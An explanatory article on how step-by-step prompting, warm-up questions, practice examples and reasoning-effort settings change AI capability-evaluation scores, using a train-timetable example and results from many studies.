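# Step-by-step prompting and warm-up questions in tests of AI capability

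## What does a capability test measure, and what can the prompt change?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in response to text. Developers, governments and outside researchers test these models to learn what they can do, such as solve graduate-level science problems or find a flaw in a piece of software. These tests are called capability evaluations. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance for testers from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, distinguishes them from propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. For example, a capability evaluation might test whether a model can write a convincing lie, while a propensity evaluation would measure how often it lies.

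A capability test usually produces a score, such as the share of questions the model answered correctly. The score depends on both the model and the prompt, which is the text the model receives before it answers. Evaluators often change the prompt in one of two ways. In step-by-step prompting, also called chain-of-thought prompting, they ask the model to write out its reasoning before the answer, or show it examples of such reasoning. In the other, they put a warm-up question before the target question, which is the one they score. Either change can raise or lower the score, and a warm-up question can also change which ability the score reflects.

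### How an earlier question becomes part of the next one

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next token. The software around it picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Developers train models to predict the next word in human writing, as *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes. Later training makes the models better at answering questions, but they still produce their answers token by token.

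Whatever a model has already written is part of the input for what it writes next. Once it writes a number, every later token depends partly on that number, whether or not the number is correct.

The same holds across a conversation. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers who send requests to the company's Claude models, explains that by default the programmer sends the whole conversation again with each new request. When a tester asks a second question, the model receives the first question, the first answer and the second question together as one input, with no separate memory of the first. The tester can also write the earlier answers, instead of using the model's own, and place them in the model's half of the conversation.

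### One question, four prompts

A small example shows how much this lets a tester change. Suppose a train leaves at 14:50 and takes 95 minutes, and the café at its destination shuts at 16:20. Can a passenger buy coffee on arrival? Ninety-five minutes is an hour and 35 minutes, so the train arrives at 16:25 and the answer is no. Anyone who rounds the journey to an hour and a half gets 16:20 and may well say yes.

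An evaluator could ask this question in at least four ways. In each, the model first receives the facts about the train and the café.

| Version | What the evaluator adds | What work remains for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | "Answer only yes or no." | It has to identify the arrival time as the thing to find, calculate it and compare it with 16:20, all before it writes a word. |
| Step by step | "Work through this step by step, then answer yes or no." | It has the same three jobs, but it can write down each result and use it for the next. |
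| Warm-up question | "When does the train arrive?", which the model answers before it gets the target question | It has to calculate the arrival time and compare it with 16:20, but the evaluator has already picked out what to calculate. |
| Warm-up question with its answer | The same question, followed by "16:25" | It only has to compare 16:25 with 16:20. |

The correct answer is "no" in every row, but giving it is evidence of different abilities. A model could pass the last version without being able to add 95 minutes to 14:50, and it could pass the third even if it would never have calculated the arrival time unprompted. The step-by-step version doesn't supply the fact or tell the model what to work out, so if it helps, that is because the model can build on results it has written down. In the third version, unlike the fourth, the model may answer the warm-up question wrongly, for example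 with "16:20", and that mistake is then in the input for the target question.

To measure the effect of one element of a prompt, evaluators need a paired baseline, in which the same target question is asked with and without that element and everything else is identical. The direct version and the warm-up version form such a pair only if both end with "Answer only yes or no." Without that instruction in the warm-up version, the model might write out steps unprompted, and the comparison would mix the effect of the warm-up questions with the effect of writing out steps.

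A single yes-or-no question proves very little, since a random guess is right half the time. Evaluators therefore ask many questions, and often ask each one more than once. *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI* (Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen) describes how a team at what is now the UK government's AI Security Institute put hundreds of questions to a model, typically collected five answers to each, and averaged the grades. The leading models of 2026 would almost certainly get the train question right under all four prompts, but the differences between the prompts matter for questions nearer the limit of a model's ability.

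### What a model can do and what it does when asked

Following the linguist Noam Chomsky, cognitive scientists distinguish competence, a person's underlying ability, from performance, what the person does on a given occasion. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) illustrates the difference with two students. One passes by cheating, without knowing the material, and the other knows it but fails out of anxiety. Researchers who study people allow for both cases. According to the paper, researchers who study language models almost always allow only for the first, questioning whether a success shows real ability but seldom whether a failure shows a lack of it.

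On the train question, a model that says "no" by luck is like the cheat, while one that can do the sum in writing but gets it wrong when it has to answer at once is like the anxious student. The required answer format can also keep a model from showing what it can do. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a false-belief test, which checks whether the test-taker can keep track of what a character wrongly believes. A model that cannot reply in the required format may still give the right continuation of the story a higher probability than the wrong one.

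That suggests avoiding prompts altogether and reading the probabilities directly. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) proposes that if "competence" means anything for a language model, it is the information in those probabilities, while the model's replies to prompts are its performance. This works well for grammar, where the evaluator can compare the probabilities of a correct and an incorrect sentence. It works less well for the train question, because the probability of "no" immediately after the question reflects what the model can do without writing anything down. Reading that probability is therefore a kind of direct-answer test, and it would miss the ability of a model that reliably gets the answer with two lines of working.

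A model that fails under one prompt might still succeed under another. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) concludes that it is particularly hard to establish that a model lacks a capability, because its success depends on how someone asks, and so on the user's skill.

The search for a better prompt has to stop somewhere, though. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen point out that an evaluator can always reach 100% by putting the correct answer in the prompt, but learns nothing from this about how the model would do on questions it has not seen. The fourth train prompt already gives away much of the answer. The claim that a model can answer a question is therefore incomplete until the evaluator says what help the prompt may contain. The position paper *Position* (2025) argues that AI evaluations commonly treat scores as measurements of capability without specifying what "capability" means for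 the test.

### Elicitation, practice examples and reasoning models

Elicitation is anything evaluators do, short of building a new model, to bring out what a model is capable of. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists several methods besides prompts: giving the model tools such as a command line, generating several answers and choosing the best, or having several copies of the model criticise one another. Step-by-step prompting and warm-up questions are among the easiest methods to use because they change only the text given to the model. Under-elicitation means testing a model in a way that leaves its score below what it could reach with reasonable effort, which can make the model look safer or weaker than it is.

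Practice examples, also called few-shot examples, are another form of elicitation that needs only text. They are solved questions that the evaluator places before the target question. For the train question, a practice example might concern a bus that leaves at 9:40, takes 50 minutes and arrives at 10:30, after a bakery has sold its last loaf at 10:15. The example contains no facts about the train, but it shows the model what sort of answer the evaluator expects and, if it includes the working, how to get there. *Agentic Large Language Models* mentions that comparisons between people and models can be uneven because people in psychological experiments often receive instructions and practice trials, while the models they are compared with get no examples. In the UK institute's experience, some models respond particularly well to practice examples, and Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen recommend tuning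 the elicitation for each model separately.

Many current models write out steps without being asked. A reasoning model is trained to write long reasoning before it answers. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide to GPT-5.5 and related models, gives a range of a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem. Programmers can adjust the amount with an effort setting, which on some models goes down to "none". Anthropic's newest models also reason by default, and Anthropic's *Thinking* lists several on which programmers cannot turn reasoning off, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5.

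A direct-answer prompt, which asks for the answer with no written reasoning before it, does not always stop a model from reasoning first. Two examples in Anthropic's programming guide ask for the Latin for "ant" and offer three options. In the example for the older Claude Opus 4.5, the programmer starts the model's reply with "The answer is (" and limits the output to one token, so the model can add only a letter. Claude Opus 5.5 does not accept a reply that the programmer has started, so the second example instructs the model to give only the letter. The visible reply is "C" both times, but the second used 32 output tokens because the model did hidden reasoning before it replied.

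If an evaluator puts the train question to such a model with "Answer only yes or no", the model may still reason before it answers, or it may skip the reasoning because the request seems simple. According to Anthropic, the evaluator can find out which happened by checking each response for a block of reasoning. On some Claude models, a prompt meant to elicit the internal reasoning in the visible answer may be refused, and a careless grader could count the refusal as a wrong answer.

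Hidden reasoning also complicates warm-up questions. Suppose the model works out the arrival time in its reasoning and replies "16:25". The reply is still in the input when the target question follows, but the reasoning may not be. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI illustrates a conversation in which the questions and replies carry over but the reasoning is dropped. Most recent Claude models keep the earlier reasoning by default if the programmer sends it back. On those models, the third and fourth train prompts can differ in two respects, because a reply written by the tester comes without reasoning. A tester who wants them to differ in only one can leave out the earlier reasoning, which Anthropic permits when the model is not using tools.

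Readers of published tests often cannot tell which of these conditions applied. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited research papers that tested language models between 2022 and early 2026. Only 21.2% of the full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was on or off. Gringras and Salahshoor argue that a claim about a model's capability that omits how the evaluators elicited it is a claim about only one test configuration.

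### Best achievable, typical and unaided performance

Even evaluators who report every detail may want different numbers from the same model, because they have different purposes.

Best achievable performance is what a skilled and persistent user could get from the model. It matters most in tests of dangerous abilities, where the worry is the most capable person who might misuse the model. The AI Security Institute notes that such people differ in prompting skill, subject knowledge and the computing power they can afford. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen would ideally repeat the elicitation for each group of users, with only the techniques that group could realistically use. In practice, their team did it once, with as wide a range of techniques as possible, and took the result as an estimate of the upper bound. They call this a compromise but see an advantage in it, because techniques that only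 experts use today may later reach everyone through ordinary chat products.

Typical performance is what an ordinary user gets from an ordinary request, so the prompt should resemble real use. A passenger hurrying for a train is unlikely to ask for step-by-step working, and might type only "in at 16:25?? can i still get coffee" or paste in a timetable. Elicitation still has a place in such a test. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, elicitation does not always mean looking for the upper bound, and the evaluator's job here is to make sure the result reflects how the model would perform in practice. A clumsy prompt that no real user would write can lower the score below the typical level as easily as an expert prompt can raise it above.

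Unaided performance is what the model does with the target question alone, with no warm-up question, practice examples or request for steps. Any steps a reasoning model writes without being asked count as its own work. The unaided score is the relevant one when nobody will be there to ask a helpful first question, for example when a model plans a whole journey by itself. On the train question, an unaided model has to identify the arrival time as the thing to find. A warm-up question removes that task, so a score obtained with one cannot replace the unaided score, even if the warm-up is realistic or skilful.

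An evaluator who wants to rank several models can give them all the same prompt or write a separate one for each. Using the same prompt shows how the models compare under one set of conditions, but if it suits one model badly, the result reveals little about what that model could do with a better prompt. Separate prompts come closer to showing the best each model can do, but the ranking then depends partly on how much effort the evaluator put into each prompt.

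## How does writing out steps change a model's answer?

Before 2022, researchers who wanted a model to show its working usually trained it on worked solutions, which are expensive to write in large numbers. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) found that a large enough model could show its working without this training if the prompt included eight worked solutions.

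### Examples with working, or one sentence

The practice examples came in two versions. Both ask how many tennis balls Roger has if he starts with five and buys two cans of three. The bare version gives only the answer, 11. The worked version first explains that two cans of three make six balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. The model then had to work out how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys six more. After the bare example, the model answered 27. After the worked one, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and gave the right answer, 9. Because both prompts use the same example questions, comparing the model's scores on each shows the effect of including the working.

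On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, the worked examples raised the score of Google's PaLM 540B from 17.9% to 56.9%. The previous best was 55%, from a version of GPT-3 trained on such problems and paired with a second model that checked its answers. On problems that take a single operation, PaLM 540B scored 94.1% with either prompt. Small models often did worse when they wrote out steps. A version of GPT-3 with about 6.7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) fell from 4.0% to 2.4% on GSM8K, and models of this size tended to write fluent but illogical steps.

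The choice of examples also mattered. When Wei and colleagues tried to get a model to reverse a list of five items, two co-authors couldn't write examples that worked, but a third wrote some that led the model to solve the task perfectly. The team concluded that ordinary prompting gives only a lower bound on what a model can do.

In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) dropped the examples and used two prompts in a row. For the train question, the first prompt would contain the facts, the question and the opening of an answer, "Let's think step by step." The model continues from there and works out the arrival time in writing. The evaluator's software then sends back the first prompt and the model's reasoning, followed by an unfinished sentence such as "Therefore, the answer (yes or no) is". The model completes the sentence, and the software grades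 the answer it finds there.

With text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the time, the method raised the score on GSM8K from 10.4% to 40.7%, and on MultiArith, a set of simpler multi-step arithmetic problems, from 17.7% to 78.7%. Kojima and colleagues also tried 15 other openings on MultiArith. "Let's think" alone reached 57.5%, while "Don't think. Just feel." got 18.8% and "Abrakadabra!" got 15.5%, so extra words helped only if they encouraged reasoning.

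The step-by-step sentence did not improve results on commonsense questions, and some of the answers marked wrong were debatable. One question asked where a well-used toy car is likely to be. The model reasoned that the car would be in a child's room and that a child's room is in a house, so it answered "house", but the answer key had "child's room".

The second prompt can also distort the comparison. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, step-by-step prompting seemed to raise the score from 12.7% to 54.8%. But guessing would score far higher than 12.7%, which suggests that many of the direct answers were in a form the software couldn't use. When Kojima and colleagues ended both prompts with a plain "The answer is", the direct answers scored 54.3% and the step-by-step ones 52.3%, so the apparent gain of 42 points had come from the wording of the ending. On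 questions about whether a coin is still heads up after several people have or haven't flipped it, the same change cut the gain from about 79 points to 34, which is still large.

### Several attempts and a vote

One mistake in the steps can make the final answer wrong. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) addressed this in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* by having the model answer the same question many times. The attempts differ because the software picks each token with some randomness. The researchers then took the most common final answer, regardless of the steps that led to it, and called this method self-consistency.

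Suppose a model answers "When does the train arrive?" ten times. It gives the correct answer, 16:25, four times, 16:20 twice, and 15:25, 16:15, 16:35 and 17:25 once each. A single attempt picked at random has a 40% chance of being right, but a vote across all ten selects 16:25 because it is the most common answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that voting can work even if the model is right only 30% of the time, provided that the wrong answers are scattered. If the model had rounded the journey to an hour and a half in six of the ten attempts, the vote would have selected 16:20.

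When a question has only two possible answers, all the wrong attempts give the same answer. If each attempt at a yes-or-no question is right 60% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of five is right about 68% of the time. If each is right 40% of the time, voting lowers the figure to about 32%. Bad working is also harder to detect from the answers to such questions. In the train example, the attempts that ended at 16:35 and 17:25 lead to the correct "no" about the coffee, so "no" wins by six votes to four, although two of the six rest on a wrong sum. Wei and colleagues noticed that models could also reach the right answer by a wrong route more easily in their yes-or-no and multiple-choice tests.

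Wang and colleagues used 40 attempts per question in their main experiments. Kojima and colleagues brought together results for PaLM 540B on GSM8K, with and without a vote:

| What the model does | No practice examples | Eight practice examples |
|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 12.5% | 17.9% |
| Writes out steps | 43.0% | 56.9% |
| Writes out steps several times, then a vote | 70.1% | 74.4% |

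All six scores come from one model and one set of questions. The bottom row is relevant to the best achievable performance, because someone with the money for 40 attempts could match it. A user who asks once gets something closer to the middle or top row.

### Why a written result helps

Nearly all of today's large language models are transformers, neural networks made of a stack of layers. To produce a token, a transformer passes the text through the layers in order. Each layer does many calculations at once, for every position in the text, but it needs the output of the layer below. The number of layers therefore limits how many dependent operations the model can perform in sequence before it produces the next token, however hard the question is. Writing out steps gets around this limit because each new token feeds an intermediate result back into the first layer.

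A model might be asked to find the final order of five numbered cups after a list of rearrangements. If it writes down the new order after each rearrangement, each line depends only on the line before it and the next rearrangement, however long the list is. If it has to answer at once, it must combine the whole list within its fixed number of layers. Complexity theorists widely conjecture that no network of fixed depth and manageable size can do that for lists of every length.

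*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares transformers with Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple AND, OR and NOT gates. It proves that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can solve if it writes out T steps. Without written steps, such a transformer can solve only problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve.

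How many steps does it take? Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked this out relative to the length of the input, n. Their central result is that whatever a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) can do in t(n) steps, some transformer can do with t(n) written tokens. They also proved upper limits, and together the results give a scale:

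| Written steps | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve |
| About log n | At most slightly more, and Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem where so few steps would help |
| About n | Any task that takes one pass through the input with a fixed amount of memory, such as tracking the cups |
| Up to a fixed power of n, such as n² | With enough such steps, every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and no others |

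Parts of this scale depend on widely accepted but unproved conjectures and on a slightly idealised transformer. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), transformers can simulate any Turing machine if the number of steps is unlimited.

Li and colleagues also tested the idea by training transformers on four tasks. Three of the tasks, including working out the combined result of several rearrangements, probably can't be done in parallel. On these, models that answered directly needed many layers or failed entirely, while models that wrote out steps succeeded with only a few layers.

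The theorems describe what a transformer could compute with the right parameters as the input grows. They don't show that training finds those parameters, or that a large model needs written steps for a short question. The train question takes one addition and one comparison, which a model with dozens of layers should easily be able to do without written steps.

Serial computation can't fully explain the results on the coin questions. A model only has to count the flips and check whether the number is even, which a transformer can do in parallel. Li and colleagues found that one layer was enough for this type of problem. Yet LaMDA 137B, another Google model, answered 49.0% of the coin questions correctly after bare examples, which is no better than guessing, and 99.6% after worked ones.

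The model evidently hadn't learned the one-step method, or didn't apply it to these questions. Writing out steps may make a task easier to learn, because each step can be familiar even when the whole problem is not. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how models reason in multiple steps, describes theoretical work that supports this. The work found that written steps can reduce the training data needed for a task to the amount needed for its hardest step.

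The survey also covers research that looked inside models while they wrote. One team found that some attention heads, the parts of a transformer that fetch information from earlier tokens, retrieved the model's latest written result for use in the next step. Another found that a model was also working toward the answer by a more direct route while it wrote out the steps. The written steps may therefore not show all of the model's computation.

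### Reasoning, extra tokens or examples?

When a prompt includes worked examples, the model sees reasoning, writes more tokens before it answers, and includes intermediate results in those tokens. Wei and colleagues tried to separate these effects with LaMDA 137B, which scored 6.5% on GSM8K after examples that gave only answers and 14.3% after worked examples.

In one test, the examples led the model to write a row of dots before its answer, one for each character in the problem's equation. It scored 6.4%, so writing more before the answer did not help by itself. In another, the examples gave the answer first and the reasoning afterwards. The prompt still contained all the reasoning, but the model had to answer before writing any of its own, and it scored 6.1%. In a third, the model wrote only an equation and then the answer. It scored 5.4% on GSM8K, though this approach did help on simpler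 problems, where the equation is easy to get from the question.

The result with dots fits the serial argument. A dot is the same whatever the model has computed so far, so it carries no result back to the bottom of the stack. But it gives the model another position for parallel computation, which a model might learn to use. Pan and colleagues report experiments in which models solved complex problems after writing only filler, and they suggest that the meaning of the steps may matter less than the computation the tokens allow. That reading seems too strong for ordinary models. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (Wang and Reid, 2026) points out that in the best-known of these experiments, the models needed unusually detailed training before they could use the filler; LaMDA had no such training.

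Several teams have put examples with faulty reasoning into prompts. In the practice example about the bus, the working might claim that a bus that leaves at 9:40 and takes 50 minutes arrives at 10:20 instead of 10:30. Pan and colleagues report that models could still reach correct answers as long as the examples kept a coherent structure.

Worked examples that contain mistakes can still help, because the model writes its own working for the target question, and that working may be sound. The model seems to learn from the examples mainly that working comes before the answer, and roughly what it looks like. "Let's think step by step" conveys much the same without an example. Examples of the wrong form are far less useful. When Kojima and colleagues put worked examples from a multiple-choice commonsense test before the MultiArith problems, text-davinci-002 scored 27.0%, compared with 88.2% after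 worked arithmetic examples.

Jin and colleagues (2024), in one of the studies of faulty working, suggested that the length of the working is what improves answers. Longer working in the examples raised scores on a range of tests, and even incorrect working could help if it was long enough. Wang and Reid doubted this, because longer examples also change what the model goes on to write. They instead collected many answers from the same model to the same question, and paired a shorter answer with one that followed the same plan but was at least one and a half times as long.

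They did this with 25 models on MATH-500, a set of maths problems. For 13 reasoning models from a range of developers, the longer answers were on average 0.5 percentage points less accurate, practically no difference. For a family of models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its reasoning model R1, the longer answers were 1.9 points more accurate. They had to pair the answers by plan because a model tends to write more when it is struggling, which makes length look harmful in a plain comparison of long and short answers.

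Wang and Reid then examined what the extra text contained. Checking a result was more common when only the longer answer was right than when only the shorter one was, both in the DeepSeek family and in other reasoning models. Restating and elaborating were not more common in those cases.

In a separate experiment, six models received a short piece of working padded with fluent text that contained no reasoning. The padding changed accuracy by between −2.5 and +4.9 points compared with the short working alone. Every model was more accurate, by 2 to 25 points, with fuller working of about the same length than with the padded version.

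This is good evidence that wordiness does little to help a model that already has a plan. It doesn't show how much a model gains from having room to abandon a bad plan and try another, because such cases were deliberately excluded from the pairs.

### From a sentence to a setting

Training can make a model check its results and try other plans more often. Long reasoning became standard through reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. For maths, the model writes many attempts at a problem with a known answer, and a program checks the final answers. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make text like the successful attempts more probable. Nobody has to write the steps or decide how many there should be. If attempts that include a check or a second method succeed more often, the model starts to include these more often, and its reasoning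 gets longer.

OpenAI released o1, the first widely known reasoning model of this kind, in September 2024. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, followed in January 2025 with R1, and published the model and an account of its training. Research on reinforcement learning for reasoning grew quickly. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), by Anand, Ramesh and colleagues, selects no papers on the subject from before 2024, eight from 2024 and 20 from 2025. Developers also returned to using worked solutions as training material, this time training smaller models on reasoning written by larger ones.

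The step-by-step instruction that greatly raised scores in 2022 may add little to a model that reasons without being asked (the next section covers its effect on current models). How much a model reasons now depends largely on the effort setting and the token budget, the maximum number of tokens it may produce, rather than only on the prompt. To get a paired baseline for written reasoning, an evaluator can therefore run the same prompt at two effort settings.

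Longer reasoning does not always improve a model's answer. Some researchers lengthen the reasoning by adding words that make the model continue when it was about to stop. Wang and Reid cite a 2025 study in which extra reasoning helped at first and then lowered accuracy. Kojima and colleagues had seen a simple form of this in 2022, when text-davinci-002 sometimes reached the right answer, then wrote unnecessary steps and ended with a wrong one.

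If the token budget is too small, the model may run out before it gives an answer, and a careless grader will record this as a failure of ability. The risk grows with the length of the problem. In the cups example, the model writes the order on a new line after every rearrangement, so a budget that is ample for ten rearrangements may run out long before a thousand. If a test uses the same budget for short and long problems, accuracy can therefore fall on the long ones even if the model makes no mistakes in its working.

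## How much does step-by-step prompting change scores now?

In 2022, adding one sentence that asked for steps could roughly quadruple a model's score on arithmetic problems. Such a request now adds little if the model already reasons before it answers, and on some tasks it lowers the score. It can still add about 20 points on hard maths when the model's built-in reasoning is switched off.

### How the prompt decided which model led

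In December 2023 Google compared its new model, Gemini Ultra, with OpenAI's GPT-4 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, including law, biology and history. The headline result in *Gemini* (2023) was 90.04% for Ultra and 87.29% for GPT-4. The exam's creators had put human experts at 89.8%, so Google could present Ultra as the first model to beat them. But Google had also tried other ways of asking:

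| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five practice examples | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| One direct answer | 84.0% | 84.2% |
| 32 attempts with written steps, then a vote | 85.0% | 87.3% |
| The same, but with a direct answer if the attempts disagree too much | 90.0% | 87.3% |

GPT-4 led under three of the four methods. The fourth uses the result of the vote only if enough of the 32 attempts agree, and otherwise uses the answer the model gives without any working. Google chose the required level of agreement using a separate set of questions. Compared with a plain vote, this method added five points to Ultra's score and nothing to GPT-4's.

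Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, responded with a more elaborate method. *Steering at the Frontier* reports that GPT-4 scored 89.1% when the software combined answers from five calls to the model, and 89.56% with 20 calls. A modified version, which also used some simpler prompts and let GPT-4 guide how to combine the answers, scored 90.10%, putting GPT-4 back in front by 0.06 points.

Both companies' figures were correct, but each was for a model combined with a procedure that takes a lot of computation. The two models' direct answers were almost equally good, so someone who planned to ask each question once had no reason to prefer Ultra on this evidence.

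### Mostly mathematics and logic

The MMLU comparison mixes the effect of written steps with the effect of voting. A few months earlier, *An automatically discovered chain-of-thought prompt generalizes to novel models and datasets* (Hebenstreit, Praas and colleagues, 2023) tested wording alone. The researchers gave six models 198 questions on common sense, science and medicine, using ten different prompts, and scored the answers from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect agreement with the answer key). GPT-4 scored 0.71 with the question alone, 0.80 with "Let's think step by step" and 0.83 with a longer version of that sentence. The averages across all six models were much closer, at 0.49, 0.51 and 0.53.

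This is weak evidence of a general benefit. The margins of error for GPT-4's 0.71 and 0.83 overlap slightly. The question-only prompt also did not forbid written steps, so GPT-4 may have written some anyway, which would make the measured gain too small.

In a much larger analysis, *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) found that the benefit depends heavily on the task. They searched 4,642 papers from three conferences and took 1,218 comparisons of step-by-step and direct-answer prompts from 110 of them. Step-by-step prompting raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, which a computer program could solve, such as sorting words or tracking objects. The average gain was 12.3 points in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. In all other categories combined, the average score was 56.8 with written steps and 56.1 without.

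Published comparisons may favour methods that worked, but Sprague and colleagues found the same pattern in their own tests of 14 models on 20 sets of questions. Gains reached 66.9 points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and 41.6 points on MATH, a set of competition problems. Step-by-step prompting barely changed scores on questions about common sense or reading comprehension. On MMLU, up to 95% of the gain came from questions where either the question or the model's response contained an equals sign.

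To find out why, the team separated planning from carrying out the plan on maths and logic problems. For a maths problem, the plan was a short Python program. The model either wrote the program and answered at once, wrote it and then worked through it in writing, or wrote it and had ordinary software run it. On many of the tests, having a plan accounted for only a small part of the gain. Most of the gain came from working through the plan in writing, and running the program usually gave even better results.

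In the train example, the plan would be to add 95 minutes to 14:50 and compare the result with 16:20. Sprague and colleagues' results suggest that writing out this plan would help less than writing out the addition. They also suggest that a model with a calculator or a code interpreter has less need for written steps on such problems.

The pattern has exceptions. Sprague and colleagues compared scores for 14 models on 13 sets of questions about knowledge, common sense and everyday reasoning, and found a statistically significant gain in 59 of the 182 comparisons. However, 26 of those 59 were on MMLU or a harder version of it, where the gain was mainly in the maths questions. Ten of the 14 models improved on StrategyQA, whose questions require several facts.

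*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) includes a clearer exception. Five small models judged whether statements about sport were plausible, and each gained between 7 and 11 points from written steps. To answer, a model has to recall which sport an athlete plays and compare it with the sport that the described action belongs to. This involves no arithmetic, but as in maths problems, the model needs an intermediate result, which it can write down and use.

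### Tasks on which written steps do harm

People do worse at some tasks when they deliberate. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) gave models six such tasks from psychology. Written reasoning significantly reduced performance on three of them: implicit statistical learning (picking up a regularity from examples without being told the rule), visual recognition, and classification where the pattern has exceptions.

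A likely reason is that these tasks are hard to do in words. A description of a face omits most of what distinguishes it from other faces, and a neat written rule omits the exceptions. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026) supports this explanation for vision, since in models that accept images, written steps made little difference to scores on perception tasks or lowered them. Only three of the six tasks showed large drops, so a task's difficulty for people is at best weak evidence of its difficulty for models.

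Written reasoning can also lead a model away from a correct answer. *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026) reports a test of MedGemma, Google's medical model, on 4,183 questions. Step-by-step prompting corrected 512 wrong answers but made 750 right answers wrong, a net loss of 238 correct answers that lowered accuracy by 5.7 percentage points. If the prompt were equally likely to help and to harm, a gap that large would almost never arise by chance.

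One question concerned organophosphate poisoning. The model identified the condition and named the antidote, atropine, but kept deliberating and chose neostigmine, which would make the patient worse. The paper suggests that medical training had given the model good habits of judgement, which the written reasoning overrode. That is plausible, but the counts of spoiled and corrected answers cannot confirm it.

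A prompt can change many individual answers even when the average score changes little. In the same counts, the prompt changed whether the answer was right on 30% of the questions, but the overall score moved by less than six points.

The effect can also depend on the model's size, as it did in 2022. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* also includes questions about anachronisms, things placed in the wrong period of history. On these questions, writing out steps raised the score of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion parameters from 75.2% to 87.0%, but lowered the score of the version with 1.5 billion parameters from 77.6% to 67.2%.

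Built-in reasoning has also lowered scores in some tests. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tests operations on individual characters, such as checking whether a word is a palindrome. A newer Alibaba model, Qwen3.6-27B, scored higher with reasoning off than on when the prompt contained one practice example. Google's Gemma4-31B scored about the same either way on four tasks, where its scores were already so high that reasoning could add little.

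Scores dropped more on one test of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) used stories that require up to four levels of belief, as in "Anna thinks that Ben thinks...". The accuracy of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 on these stories fell from 83.8% at the lowest effort setting to 69.3% at the highest. On two other sets of theory-of-mind questions, the effort setting made almost no difference.

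Gong and colleagues attribute the drop to excessive reasoning, but some of the failures at high effort may have been responses that reached the test's token limit before they were finished. The team limited each response to 2,048 tokens where the model allowed it. The wrong answers of another reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, were concentrated in responses of about 8,000 to 10,000 characters, roughly the length of 2,048 tokens of English. When the team stopped a small Qwen model's reasoning after 1,500 tokens and made it answer, its score rose from 48.1% to 70.6%.

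### When the model already writes steps

Meincke and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of asking models to work step by step. For models without built-in reasoning, the instruction generally raised the average score a little, particularly if the model did not already work in steps by default. For reasoning models, it raised scores marginally or not at all, and responses took considerably more time and tokens.

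Meincke and colleagues also found that the instruction could make answers more variable. For example, a model might answer one question correctly in ten out of ten attempts and another in two out of ten. With written steps, it might answer the first correctly nine times and the second six times. Its average would rise from 60% to 75%, but it would no longer get the first question right every time, so a user who needs a reliable answer to that question would be worse off.

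Worked examples can now hurt scores more than the plain instruction does. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from 2024 on GSM8K. Mathstral specialises in maths, Qwen2.5 is a general model with strong maths results, and Llama 3.1 is a general model without special training for reasoning. The table gives the best score for each kind of worked example across tests with one to 16 examples.

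| Prompt | Mathstral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 83.8% | 88.6% | 67.3% |
| Question and "Let's think step by step" | 86.1% | 90.9% | 81.4% |
| Worked examples from GSM8K | 74.2% | 87.6% | 80.3% |
| Worked examples that the model itself had written | 85.5% | 91.6% | 84.4% |

Adding GSM8K's own examples to the prompt, the standard choice for this test, lowered Mathstral's score by almost ten points compared with the question alone. Pushkin and colleagues found that Qwen lost about five points, but only one point in the variant of their test that suited it best. Examples in the model's own style lowered scores much less or even raised them, so the drop seems to come from making the model imitate someone else's way of setting out a solution.

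Llama scored higher with every kind of guidance. When asked a question about mixing fruit drinks without guidance, it first gave a wrong answer, 16 litres, and then wrote out its working. The working reached the correct figure of 15, but Llama then repeated its first answer. Telling the model to think step by step makes it more likely to write its working before its answer.

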